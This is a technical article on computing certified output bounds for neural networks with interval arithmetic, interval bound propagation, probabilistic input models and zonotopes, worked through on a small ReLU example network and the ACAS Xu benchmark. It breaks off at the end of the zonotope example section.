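# Certified output bounds for neural networks when the inputs are known only as sets or belief functions

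## The problem: bounding a network's output over a set of inputs

A certified output bound for a neural network is a range that provably contains every output the network can give for inputs in a stated set. Such bounds matter when mistakes have serious consequences, as in aircraft control, and when nobody knows the exact input in advance, because sensors are noisy or the network must work across a region of conditions. The usual alternative is to test the network on many individual inputs, which can expose errors but checks only finitely many of the infinitely many possible inputs.

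The way to compute a bound depends on what is known about the input. Often this is only a set of possible values, which leads to a guaranteed range for the output. Interval arithmetic is the oldest tool for computing with sets of numbers. Sometimes we also have probabilistic information, but not enough to determine a distribution. Belief functions can represent this information by assigning probabilities to sets rather than points, and they lead to guaranteed bounds on the probability of an output event.

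### Networks, reachable sets and sound bounds

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a vector z, forms the affine map Wz + b, and applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. Training sets the weight matrix W and the bias vector b. Most verification work uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation, max(0, x). A neuron is one entry of a layer, together with its weights and activation. The output layer often has no activation. Because affine maps and ReLU are piecewise linear, a ReLU network is too. Its input space divides into polyhedral regions, and the network is affine on each region.

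Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem as an implication. Given a network f, an input set X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the task is to show that

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

The reachable set R = {f(x) : x ∈ X} contains the network's outputs for all inputs in X, and the property holds exactly when R lies inside Y. For an image classifier, X might contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and Y every output vector in which the correct label has the highest score. For a controller, Y might be the set of safe commands.

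Computing R exactly can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Many methods therefore compute a larger, simpler set that contains R. If this set lies inside Y, so does R, and the property holds. If it extends outside Y, the points outside may be ones that no input produces, so the method must return "unknown" or do more computation.

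A method is sound if the set it computes contains every possible output. Liu and colleagues similarly call a verification tool sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. They call it complete if it also decides every case correctly and never returns "unknown". The range from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound for every network, so a useful bound must also be tight, meaning close to the true range. The difference between the computed range and the true range is the excess. These definitions assume exact real arithmetic, whereas most tools calculate in floating point. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their own solver therefore did not yet have a strict soundness guarantee.

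The excess comes mostly from the activations, at least for methods that can represent the image of a set under an affine map exactly. A ReLU neuron passes its input on unchanged if that input stays positive over the whole input set, and outputs zero if it stays negative. In both cases the neuron is linear over the set, so these methods need not lose any precision there. A neuron is unstable when its computed input range contains both negative and positive values. The computed range can be wider than the true one, so a loose bound in an early layer can make a later neuron count as unstable even though its input never changes sign. Excess in one layer therefore tends to produce more in the next.

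### A network small enough to solve by hand

Goubault and Putot, in *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, a set of lecture slides, use a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The inputs are x1 in [-2, 2] and x2 in [-1, 1]. All biases are zero, and the network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),

y1 = h1 - h2, y2 = h1 + h2.

Both x1 - x2 and x1 + x2 range from -3 to 3, so both hidden neurons are unstable. Their signs split the input rectangle into four regions, and on each region the network is affine:

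| Sign of x1 - x2 | Sign of x1 + x2 | y1 | y2 | Range of y1 | Range of y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | -2·x2 | 2·x1 | [-2, 2] | [0, 4] |
| positive | negative | x1 - x2 | x1 - x2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| negative | positive | -x1 - x2 | x1 + x2 | [-2, 0] | [0, 2] |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper limit in the second row is 2 because x1 + x2 is negative there, so x1 is less than -x2, and x1 - x2 is less than -2·x2, which is at most 2. The same argument with the sign of x2 reversed gives the limit in the third row. The union over the four regions gives the exact ranges, y1 in [-2, 2] and y2 in [0, 4]. The network attains all four endpoints. For example, y1 equals -2 whenever x2 = 1 and x1 is at least 1, and y2 equals 4 whenever x1 = 2.

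We can measure any method against these ranges. Plain interval arithmetic gives [-3, 3] for y1, which is sound but has width 6, while the true range has width 4. A range of [-1.9, 1.9] would be narrower but unsound.

Even exact ranges for both outputs do not describe the reachable set. Since h1 and h2 are never negative, y2 is at least as large as the absolute value of y1. No input can therefore produce the pair y1 = 2, y2 = 0, although it lies in the box [-2, 2] × [0, 4]. The reachable set is a pentagon that fills three quarters of the box. The difference matters when a property involves both outputs. For example, Goubault and Putot ask whether this network's output can satisfy y1 ≤ -2 and y2 ≥ 2 together. It can, because the input (1.5, 1) gives hidden values 0.5 and 2.5, and so outputs -2 and 3.

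### Why sampling gives only an inner estimate

Running the network on many inputs from the set and recording the smallest and largest outputs gives an inner estimate of the true output range. Every recorded value is an actual output, so the recorded range lies inside the true range, but it does not bound the outputs for untested inputs. A sound bound encloses the true range. Computing both is useful because each true endpoint must lie between the inner estimate and the sound bound, so the gap between them limits how loose the sound bound can be.

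In the example network, for t between 0 and 2, y1 ≤ -t exactly when x2 ≥ t/2 and x1 + x2 ≥ t. For t = 1.9, this region covers about 0.67% of the input rectangle, so 100 uniformly random inputs all miss it about half the time. The inputs with y1 = -2 form a line segment on the edge of the rectangle. This segment has no area, so random sampling hits it with probability zero.

With two inputs, a few thousand samples approximate the output bounds closely enough for most purposes. But the number of points in a grid grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten points per input, a grid has 100 points for two inputs, 100,000 for five, and 10³⁰⁷² for an image network with 3,072. Even with few inputs, a fine grid does not prove a bound without a proven limit on how fast the output can change between grid points, and computing that limit is itself a certification problem.

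SobolBox, a sampling tool, illustrates the difference. It was entered in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between verification tools that began in 2020, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes its developer's description. The tool spreads points evenly over the input set, refines the extreme values by local optimisation, and compares the result with the property. When it finds a violating input, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once. When it finds none, it can return "unsat", the standard label for "no violation exists", but the description calls this answer "high-confidence but unsound".

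### Three kinds of knowledge about the input

Sometimes an input is known only to lie in a set. For example, a manufacturer may guarantee that a sensor errs by at most 0.1 and give no further detail. Every value within 0.1 of the reading is then possible, and there is no basis for treating some as more likely than others. The corresponding guarantee for the network is a range that contains its output for every input in the set, or a verdict on whether a property holds for the whole set.

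At the other extreme, the distribution of the inputs is known, and the probability of an event can be computed exactly for the example network. Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform over their intervals. The event y1 ≤ -2 occurs only on the segment where x2 = 1 and x1 ≥ 1, so P(y1 ≤ -2) = 0. If x1 ≥ 1, both x1 - x2 and x1 + x2 are non-negative, so y2 = 2·x1 ≥ 2. If x1 < 1, y2 is below 2 in every region of the table. So y2 ≥ 2 exactly when x1 ≥ 1, which covers a quarter of the interval [-2, 2], and P(y2 ≥ 2) = 0.25. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, report guaranteed bounds that approach these values. When they describe each input by 1,000 weighted intervals, the probabilities lie in [0, 0.000003] and [0.25, 0.251].

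Neither answer depends on the inputs being independent, because the distribution of a single input determines each event's probability. The probability of other events can depend on how the inputs are related. For example, the event y1 ≤ -1 requires x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and has probability 0.109 if the inputs are independent. If each input is uniform but the relation between them is unknown, the probability can be anything from 0 (when high values of x2 always occur with low values of x1) to 0.25 (when they always occur with high values of x1).

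In real applications, we often know more about an input than its set of possible values but less than its full distribution. Goubault and Putot give as examples a normal variable whose mean and variance are known only to intervals, and a sensor reading V + ε, where V may be anywhere in [a, b] and ε is random. If a sensor error is normal with standard deviation 1, and calibration has fixed its mean only to the interval [0, 1], the probability of an error above 2 is 2.3% if the mean is 0 and 15.9% if the mean is 1. We can conclude from the calibration only that the probability lies between these figures. The calibration doesn't justify treating the mean as uniformly distributed, which would give a single figure of 7.5%. If the true mean is 1, errors above 2 occur about twice as often as that. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based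 Probability Box Propagation*, make the general point that an analysis reflects real input perturbations only if the representation of input uncertainty is well chosen.

How tightly we can bound the probability that y2 ≥ 2 depends on what we know about the input. If we know only the input rectangle, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If x1 is uniform, it is exactly 0.25. If we know only that x1 falls in [-2, 0] half the time and in [0, 2] the other half, the probability lies between 0 and 0.5, because anywhere from none to all of the mass in [0, 2] could be above 1.

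### ACAS Xu, the standard benchmark

The most common benchmark in this literature comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original logic is a lookup table of scores for possible manoeuvres. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table needed over 2 GB even after downsampling shrank it by a factor of 180, which was too much for certified avionics. They trained neural networks to approximate the table and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another way to compress the tables, which still take up several gigabytes.

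The version Katz and colleagues introduced as a verification problem has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off combinations, compared with four in the example network. The five inputs are the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out faulty behaviour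 in a continuous network.

Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. The distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km), the aircraft's speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, and both angles are unrestricted. "Clear of conflict" should then never have the highest score, which marks the worst of the five options. VNN-COMP, which still used ACAS Xu in 2026, expresses a property as an input condition and an output condition that together describe a counterexample. The tool has to find a counterexample or prove that none exists (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For property 2, a counterexample is an input in the stated set for which the "clear of conflict" score exceeds the other four.

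It is better to bound the differences between the five scores than to bound each score separately, because the separate ranges overlap and will rarely settle the question. Subtracting one output from another is an affine map, so it can be merged into the last layer. If the weak-left score minus the "clear of conflict" score has a positive lower bound over the whole input set, property 2 holds. The property can also hold without such a bound, since the worst option may be weak left for some inputs and strong right for others.

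Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was not "clear of conflict". It held on one and failed on 35. They report these failures as acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is distant. A single counterexample is enough for a verdict of "violated", so the verdict does not show whether violations fill half of the input set or a tiny part of it. Telling these cases apart requires the probability of a violation, which depends on how likely the different inputs are. For an aircraft, those likelihoods are themselves uncertain because, as Julian and colleagues note, the surveillance sensors that supply the inputs are imperfect.

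## Interval arithmetic, from the 1960s to neural networks

An interval [a, b] stands for all the numbers from a to b, and interval arithmetic extends ordinary calculation to intervals. Rosalind Young published rules for this in 1931, and Mieczysław Warmus and Teruo Sunaga published their own versions in 1956 and 1958. The modern subject dates from Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966), which turned the rules into a general method for bounding errors in computer calculations. Applying these rules to a neural network gives the simplest certified output bound.

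### The rules and why they are sound

For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the basic rules are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],

[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d, b - c],

[a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].

Division by [c, d] is multiplication by [1/d, 1/c] if [c, d] does not contain zero. A function g that never decreases sends [a, b] to [g(a), g(b)]. ReLU never decreases, so it sends [a, b] to [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

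The sum rule follows from adding the inequalities a ≤ x ≤ b and c ≤ y ≤ d, and the difference rule follows from adding a ≤ x ≤ b and -d ≤ -y ≤ -c. For fixed y, the product xy is linear in x, so it lies between ay and by. These are linear in y, so ay lies between ac and ad, and by lies between bc and bd. Therefore xy lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. If a function g never decreases, a ≤ x ≤ b implies g(a) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(b).

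Soundness carries over to longer calculations by induction. For any input in the box, the input values lie in their intervals. If the intervals computed so far contain the corresponding intermediate values, the next rule produces an interval that contains the next value, so the last interval contains the output. On a computer, the proof also requires rounding lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. If the machine keeps one decimal place, rounding the endpoints of [1.26, 1.34] to the nearest value gives [1.3, 1.3], which keeps only one point of the interval, while outward rounding gives the sound result [1.2, 1.4].

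### The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

The proof never uses any relation between x and y, so the rules are general but loose. This looseness is called the dependency problem. For example, x - x is always zero, but if x lies in [-2, 2], the difference rule gives [-4, 4] because it allows the first x to be 2 while the second is -2.

Rewriting a formula sometimes removes the overestimation. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic evaluates x(1 - x) as [0, 1] · [0, 1] = [0, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.25]. The same function written as 0.25 - (x - 0.5)² contains x only once, and interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 0.25]. In general, the result is exact for a continuous function if each variable appears only once. Neural networks rarely allow such a rewriting, because each input feeds many neurons and later layers combine their outputs.

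The same weakness has a geometric form, called the wrapping effect. One interval per variable describes a box with sides parallel to the axes, and a linear map usually turns such a box into a tilted shape. In the example network, the first layer computes x1 - x2 and x1 + x2. This rotates the input rectangle by 45 degrees and stretches it to an area of 16, with corners (3, 1), (1, 3), (-3, -1) and (-1, -3). The smallest axis-aligned box around it is [-3, 3] × [-3, 3], with area 36. Each interval is exact, but more than half of the box consists of pairs that no input produces.

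Repeated wrapping compounds the excess. Rotating the square [-1, 1] × [-1, 1] by 45 degrees eight times returns it to where it started. If we enclose the result in a new box after every rotation, the box grows by a factor of √2 each time and ends up 16 times as wide as the true set.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules to a network layer by layer, with one interval per neuron. For affine layers, it helps to write each interval as a centre and a radius. If a layer's input z lies between the vectors l and u, let c = (l + u)/2 and r = (u - l)/2. Every entry of z then has the form c_j + r_j·e_j, with e_j between -1 and 1, and entry i of Wz + b equals

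(Wc + b)_i + Σ_j W_ij·r_j·e_j.

The sum is largest when each e_j is 1 or -1, matching the sign of W_ij, which gives Σ_j |W_ij|·r_j. Its smallest value is the negative of this. The centre therefore maps to Wc + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. For an activation that never decreases, the output bounds are its values at the endpoints c - r and c + r.

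This form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, while working with the endpoints throughout would need four. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) put the total computation at about two ordinary evaluations of the network (forward passes).

In the example network, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (2, 1). The first layer turns these into centre (0, 0) and radius (3, 3), and ReLU cuts both intervals from [-3, 3] to [0, 3], which has centre 1.5 and radius 1.5. The output layer gives centre (0, 3) and radius (3, 3), so IBP returns y1 in [-3, 3] and y2 in [0, 6]. The true ranges are [-2, 2] and [0, 4], so both computed ranges are 50% wider than the true ones. IBP cannot prove, for instance, that y1 stays above -2.5.

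All of this excess enters at the output layer. Every interval before it is exact, since h1 and h2 each take all values from 0 to 3. But y2 = 6 would require h1 = h2 = 3, which is impossible because h1 is 3 only if x2 = -1 and h2 is 3 only if x2 = 1. Similarly, y1 = 3 would require h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, but h2 is 1 at the only input where h1 is 3.

The same loss occurs if we remove the ReLUs. The outputs are then -2·x2 and 2·x1, with ranges [-2, 2] and [-4, 4], but IBP gives [-6, 6] for both. Multiplying the two weight matrices before bounding gives the exact ranges, because x1 then cancels in the first output and x2 in the second. For two linear layers, IBP computes the radius |W2||W1|r, which is never smaller than the merged layer's radius, |W2W1|r. Methods that represent affine images exactly avoid this loss.

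For the same reason, merging the subtraction of two outputs into the last layer gives tighter bounds on their difference, as with the ACAS Xu scores. In the example, subtracting the computed ranges gives [0, 6] - [-3, 3] = [-3, 9] for y2 - y1, while bounding y2 - y1 = 2·h2 directly gives the exact range [0, 6]. Gowal and colleagues apply this step to a classifier's scores.

The excess can be much greater in larger networks. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared IBP with a method that represents each neuron as a linear function of the inputs plus error terms. For input intervals 0.02 wide, a network with three layers of 50 neurons had an average output width of 4.7 under IBP and 0.62 under the linear method. With four layers of 1,024 neurons, the widths were 1,089 and 1.20. Because the linear method also overestimates,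 the IBP width of 1,089 is at least 900 times the true width. For this larger network, IBP took about 1 millisecond on a graphics processor and the linear method took about 5.

### Training networks that are easy to bound

Adversarial training does not necessarily tighten a network's interval bounds, even though it aims to make the network resist small input changes. It searches for a damaging change to each training input and trains on the result. Szász and Bánhelyi examined three networks, each with six layers of 500 neurons. The linear method gave a width of 0.08 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for one trained adversarially against changes of 0.1, but the IBP width rose from 35 to 96. With stronger adversarial training, against changes of 0.3, the IBP width was still 30.

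In 2018, two groups put the bounds themselves into training. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained on bounds from intervals and from richer sets, including zonotopes. Gowal and colleagues used intervals only and changed the loss and the training schedule. They trained image classifiers for which every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to ε. The possible images then form a box around each training image. For scores s and correct class t, their loss is

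L = κ·ℓ(s, t) + (1 - κ)·ℓ(ŝ, t).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss that falls when the correct class's score rises and grows when any other score rises. The vector ŝ contains the IBP lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all other classes. The second term is therefore at least as large as the loss on any image in the box, and gradient descent can reduce it. Gowal and colleagues lowered κ from 1 to 0.5 during training and raised ε from 0 to its target. Without the gradual increase in ε, training became unstable.

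They report the verified error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or cannot be shown to classify correctly throughout the box. They measured it by running an exact solver with a time limit, then compared the result with the error that IBP alone could certify on the same networks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

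| Images and ε | Best earlier verified error | IBP-trained, exact solver | IBP-trained, IBP bounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

In the last two rows, IBP alone certifies almost as much as the exact solver. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, at 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the exact solver, and a method based on tighter bounds trained better networks there. IBP was faster than the tighter method, taking 3.5 seconds for a pass through the training data on a small MNIST network, compared with two minutes. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds.

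Training can reduce the IBP loss by making the outputs less sensitive to the inputs or finding weights for which IBP has less excess. The second requires that an input's effects along different paths reinforce each other instead of cancelling, as the formula |W2||W1|r indicates. Both changes restrict the weights, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and ε = 1/255. IBP training raised the error on unperturbed images from 48.84% to 84.04%. The verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

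### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Training against certified bounds is now called certified training, and IBP is still its main tool, although much tighter bounds exist. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to loose bounds being relatively smooth and continuous, which makes them easier to optimise. A tighter bound can therefore be worse for training a network, even if it is better for checking a finished one.

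Most recent methods combine IBP with attacks. An attack finds one damaging image in the box, so the loss on that image is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while IBP gives an upper bound. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average, α times the IBP loss plus 1 - α times the attack loss. SABR runs IBP on a smaller box around the image that the attack found. Both methods' losses can be smaller than the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the final certificate, because a separate complete verifier checks the trained network.

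The weights in these losses set the balance between accuracy on unchanged images and certified accuracy, the share of images proved to be classified correctly throughout the box. Earlier papers usually reported one setting per method, so a method could look better only because its developers had tuned it more carefully or chosen a different trade-off. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, tried up to 250 settings but also tuned each method towards a single trade-off. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead searched for each method's whole set of best trade-offs, those where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They used the same search budget for IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds at the output.

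Many of the settings they found beat the published results on both measures. The advances of recent years were smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger ε. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where accuracy on unchanged images was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results. For comparison, the 2018 networks had certified accuracies of 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 32% at 8/255.

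De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to reproduce the output of the teacher's last hidden layer while minimising a certified training loss. This significantly improved the trade-off between standard accuracy and certified robustness on image benchmarks, and the new networks far surpassed their teachers in certified robustness. Even so, De Palma describes the standard accuracy of the best certified networks as far from ideal.

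Guel and Ceberio, in *Exploration of Interval Neural Networks for Handling Uncertainty*, instead use interval training because they want the width of the output interval to indicate how uncertain a classification is. Most of their losses penalize width to keep the intervals informative.

### Interval prediction in engineering

Engineers often replace a slow physical simulation with a neural network, called a surrogate, and then ask how far the output can move when the inputs vary within intervals. The usual method runs two optimisations on the surrogate for each input interval, one to find the minimum output and one to find the maximum. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, March 2026) compares this with methods that compute an output interval directly.

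Direct regression uses an ordinary network to predict the two output endpoints from the input endpoints. The second approach passes the input interval through a network with IBP or with CROWN, which uses linear bounds. The third also makes the network's weights intervals. Faza and colleagues also trained versions of IBP and CROWN to match only the midpoint of each output interval.

Their simplest test uses the function sin(2x)·e^(-x) + 1 with a little random noise. The table gives average results after training on 50 pairs of input and output intervals. Error is the root mean square error of the lower and upper endpoints, and coverage is the average share of the true interval that the predicted interval contains.

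| Method | Error (lower, upper) | Coverage | Width relative to true | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | 0.023, 0.026 | 91% | 1.05 | 0.088 s |
| IBP | 0.029, 0.027 | 83% | 0.94 | 0.001 s |
| CROWN | 0.033, 0.049 | 71% | 0.82 | 0.022 s |
| Interval weights | 0.019, 0.019 | 93% | 1.05 | 0.283 s |
| IBP, midpoint training | 0.297, 0.299 | 99.7% | 3.67 | 0.001 s |
| Optimisation | 0.043, 0.053 | 46% | 0.47 | 213 s |

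IBP and CROWN ran in different software from the other methods, so small differences in running time mean little, but optimisation was at least several hundred times slower. Faza and colleagues attribute optimisation's low coverage to its surrogate, which predicts only the average response and ignores the noise.

Only some of these intervals carry a guarantee. IBP and CROWN enclose every output of the trained network for inputs in the given interval. With interval weights, the result encloses the outputs of every network whose weights lie in the weight intervals. Direct regression predicts two endpoints without guaranteeing that they enclose the outputs, and it needs a training penalty to discourage the lower endpoint from exceeding the upper one. Optimisation returns values that the surrogate takes, so, like sampling, it gives an interval that is too narrow unless it finds the true extremes.

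None of the methods guarantees anything about the physical system, because the network only approximates it. This is why, in the table, a sound IBP interval can miss 17% of the true interval. Training fitted the IBP interval to the data, so the small IBP error doesn't show that the bounds are tight for the network, whose own range may be narrower.

The results were less stable on a one-dimensional Poisson equation solved at 100 points. With 500 training examples, all the main methods reached fairly small errors, and CROWN had the smallest. Faza and colleagues then trained on intervals built by grouping similar simulation runs, since real engineering data rarely contain true output intervals. Some runs with IBP and with interval weights failed to converge, which they attribute to the dependency problem, because it can inflate the bounds so much that training becomes unstable. CROWN with midpoint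 training performed best in that test, while IBP with midpoint training did best on a two-dimensional flow problem.

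## Affine forms and zonotopes, from the 1990s to the network verifiers of 2018

Affine arithmetic addresses the dependency problem by writing each quantity as a linear expression in shared variables, so that terms from the same source can cancel. João Comba and Jorge Stolfi published the method in 1993 for computer graphics, and Stolfi later developed it with Luiz Henrique de Figueiredo. The values that several affine expressions can take together form a zonotope. In 2018, zonotopes made it possible to verify image networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

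### Affine forms

An affine form represents a quantity x as

x = c + g1·ε1 + g2·ε2 + … + gq·εq,

where c and the coefficients g are known numbers and each noise symbol ε can take any value between -1 and 1. A noise symbol stands for one source of uncertainty, and several quantities can share it. If x lies in [-2, 2], its form is 2·ε1, and x - x becomes 2·ε1 - 2·ε1 = 0.

Adding two affine forms or multiplying one by a constant only changes the coefficients, so the result is exact. A product of two uncertain quantities usually has no exact affine form, so affine arithmetic replaces it with a linear approximation and adds a new noise symbol to cover the error. Take x(1 - x) for x in [0, 1] again. With x = 0.5 + 0.5·ε, the product is 0.25 - 0.25·ε². Since ε² lies between 0 and 1, we can write this as 0.125 + 0.125·η with a new noise symbol η, which gives the exact range, [0, 0.25].

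Affine forms can also do worse than intervals. For x(2x + 1) on the same interval, the product is 1 + 1.5·ε + 0.5·ε², which becomes the affine form 1.25 + 1.5·ε + 0.25·η. The range of this form is [-0.5, 3], although the product is never negative. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range here, [0, 1] · [1, 3] = [0, 3]. The advantage of affine forms is greatest for narrow inputs. For a smooth function, the error they add in one step shrinks with the square of the input width, while the corresponding error in interval arithmetic shrinks only in proportion to the width.

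Rounding also needs different treatment, because neither up nor down is a safe direction for a coefficient whose noise symbol also appears in other forms. An implementation can bound the rounding errors and add that bound to the coefficient of a new noise symbol.

### Program analysis and reachability

With floating-point programs, as with neural networks, engineers want to know what values a variable can take for any permitted input. The French atomic energy commission (CEA) has developed a tool for this, Fluctuat, since 2001, with help from Goubault and Putot. Fluctuat represents the variables of C and Ada programs by affine forms. David Delmas and colleagues described its use on safety-critical avionics software in 2009.

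Fluctuat applies abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analysis replaces every operation on numbers with an operation on sets of a chosen shape, such as boxes, zonotopes or general polyhedra. If each replacement is sound, so is the whole analysis. More expressive shapes usually give tighter results but require more computation.

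Control engineers came to zonotopes through reachability analysis, which encloses all the states a physical system can enter. In 2005, Antoine Girard used them for linear systems with uncertain inputs. Each time step applies a linear map to the current set and then adds a set of possible disturbances. Using boxes here causes the wrapping effect, as with the repeatedly rotated square, but zonotopes avoid it because a linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope.

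### Operations on zonotopes

If n quantities share q noise symbols, their constant terms form a vector c and their coefficients form a matrix G, with one row per quantity and one column per noise symbol. The zonotope is the set of points c + Gε with every entry of ε between -1 and 1. Each column of G, called a generator, contributes a line segment, and the zonotope is the sum of these segments, moved so that its centre is c. It is convex and symmetric about c. A box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes.

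For an affine layer,

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The same ε appears on both sides, so the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG contains exactly the images of the original points.

Coordinate i of a point equals c_i + Σ_j G_ij·ε_j. We can choose each noise symbol separately, so the sum is largest when every ε_j is 1 or -1 with the same sign as G_ij. The range of the coordinate is therefore

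c_i ± Σ_j |G_ij|.

This range is exact for the zonotope. The same argument gives the exact range of any linear function of the coordinates, such as the difference between two class scores.

The input zonotope of the example network has centre (0, 0) and generators (2, 0) and (0, 1). If we remove the ReLUs, the first layer maps the generators to (2, 2) and (-1, 1), and the output layer maps those to (0, 4) and (-2, 0). The outputs are then y1 = -2·ε2 and y2 = 4·ε1, with ranges [-2, 2] and [-4, 4]. Both ranges are exact, unlike the IBP ranges.

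### The ReLU step

A stable neuron is easy to handle because its affine form either stays the same or becomes zero. An unstable neuron, with input range [l, u] where l < 0 < u, bends the set, so the result is generally not a zonotope.

The solution is to approximate ReLU by a line λx and cover the error with a new noise symbol. For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the error max(0, x) - λx equals -λx when x is negative and (1 - λ)x when x is positive. It is therefore never negative, it is zero at x = 0, and its largest value is

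D = max(-λl, (1 - λ)u).

So for every x in [l, u] there is a value of ε_new in [-1, 1] for which

max(0, x) = λx + D/2 + (D/2)·ε_new.

This proves that the step is sound for one neuron. It is also sound for the whole layer, because any input to the network fixes the values of the existing noise symbols, and we can then choose a suitable value for each new one. The zonotope therefore contains the layer's complete output vector.

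The expression -λl grows with λ and (1 - λ)u falls, so D is smallest where the two are equal. Solving -λl = (1 - λ)u gives

λ = u/(u - l), μ = D/2 = -λl/2,

and the neuron's output becomes λx + μ + μ·ε_new. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced this step in a verifier called DeepZ.

In a plot of the neuron's output against its input, the step encloses the ReLU graph in a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u. The upper edge joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower edge is parallel to it and passes through the bend at the origin. For l = -1 and u = 1, an example in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the slope is 0.5 and the centre of the parallelogram is (0, 0.25). The parallelogram has area 1, compared with 2 for the box that interval arithmetic uses and 0.5 for the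 smallest convex set around the graph, which is a triangle. In general, the parallelogram has exactly twice the area of the triangle.

Singh and colleagues proved that this slope gives the parallelogram with the least area among all sound ones of this kind. The result concerns one neuron at a time and doesn't guarantee the tightest bounds on the network's output. Minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope would be more direct, but they rejected it because it would take too much computation. It would also rule out handling each neuron separately.

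### The example network

The inputs are x1 = 2·ε1 and x2 = ε2, so the hidden neurons receive 2·ε1 - ε2 and 2·ε1 + ε2. Both have range [-3, 3], which gives λ = 3/6 = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 · 3/2 = 0.75. With one new noise symbol for each neuron,

h1 = 0.75 + ε1 - 0.5·ε2 + 0.75·ε3,

h2 = 0.75 + ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.75·ε4.

The output layer subtracts and adds these forms:

y1 = -ε2 + 0.75·ε3 - 0.75·ε4,

y2 = 1.5 + 2·ε1 + 0.75·ε3 + 0.75·ε4.

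Summing the absolute coefficients gives y1 in [-2.5, 2.5] and y2 in [-2, 5].

The bound on y1 is tighter than IBP's [-3, 3] because h1 and h2 share ε1, which cancels. The remaining excess comes from ε3 and ε4, which vary freely in the zonotope even though the input determines them. For example, y1 = 2.5 requires ε2 = -1, ε3 = 1 and ε4 = -1. No input satisfies all three conditions, because the first means x2 = -1, the second then requires x1 - x2 = 3, so x1 = 2, and the third requires x1 + x2 = 0, so x1 = 1.

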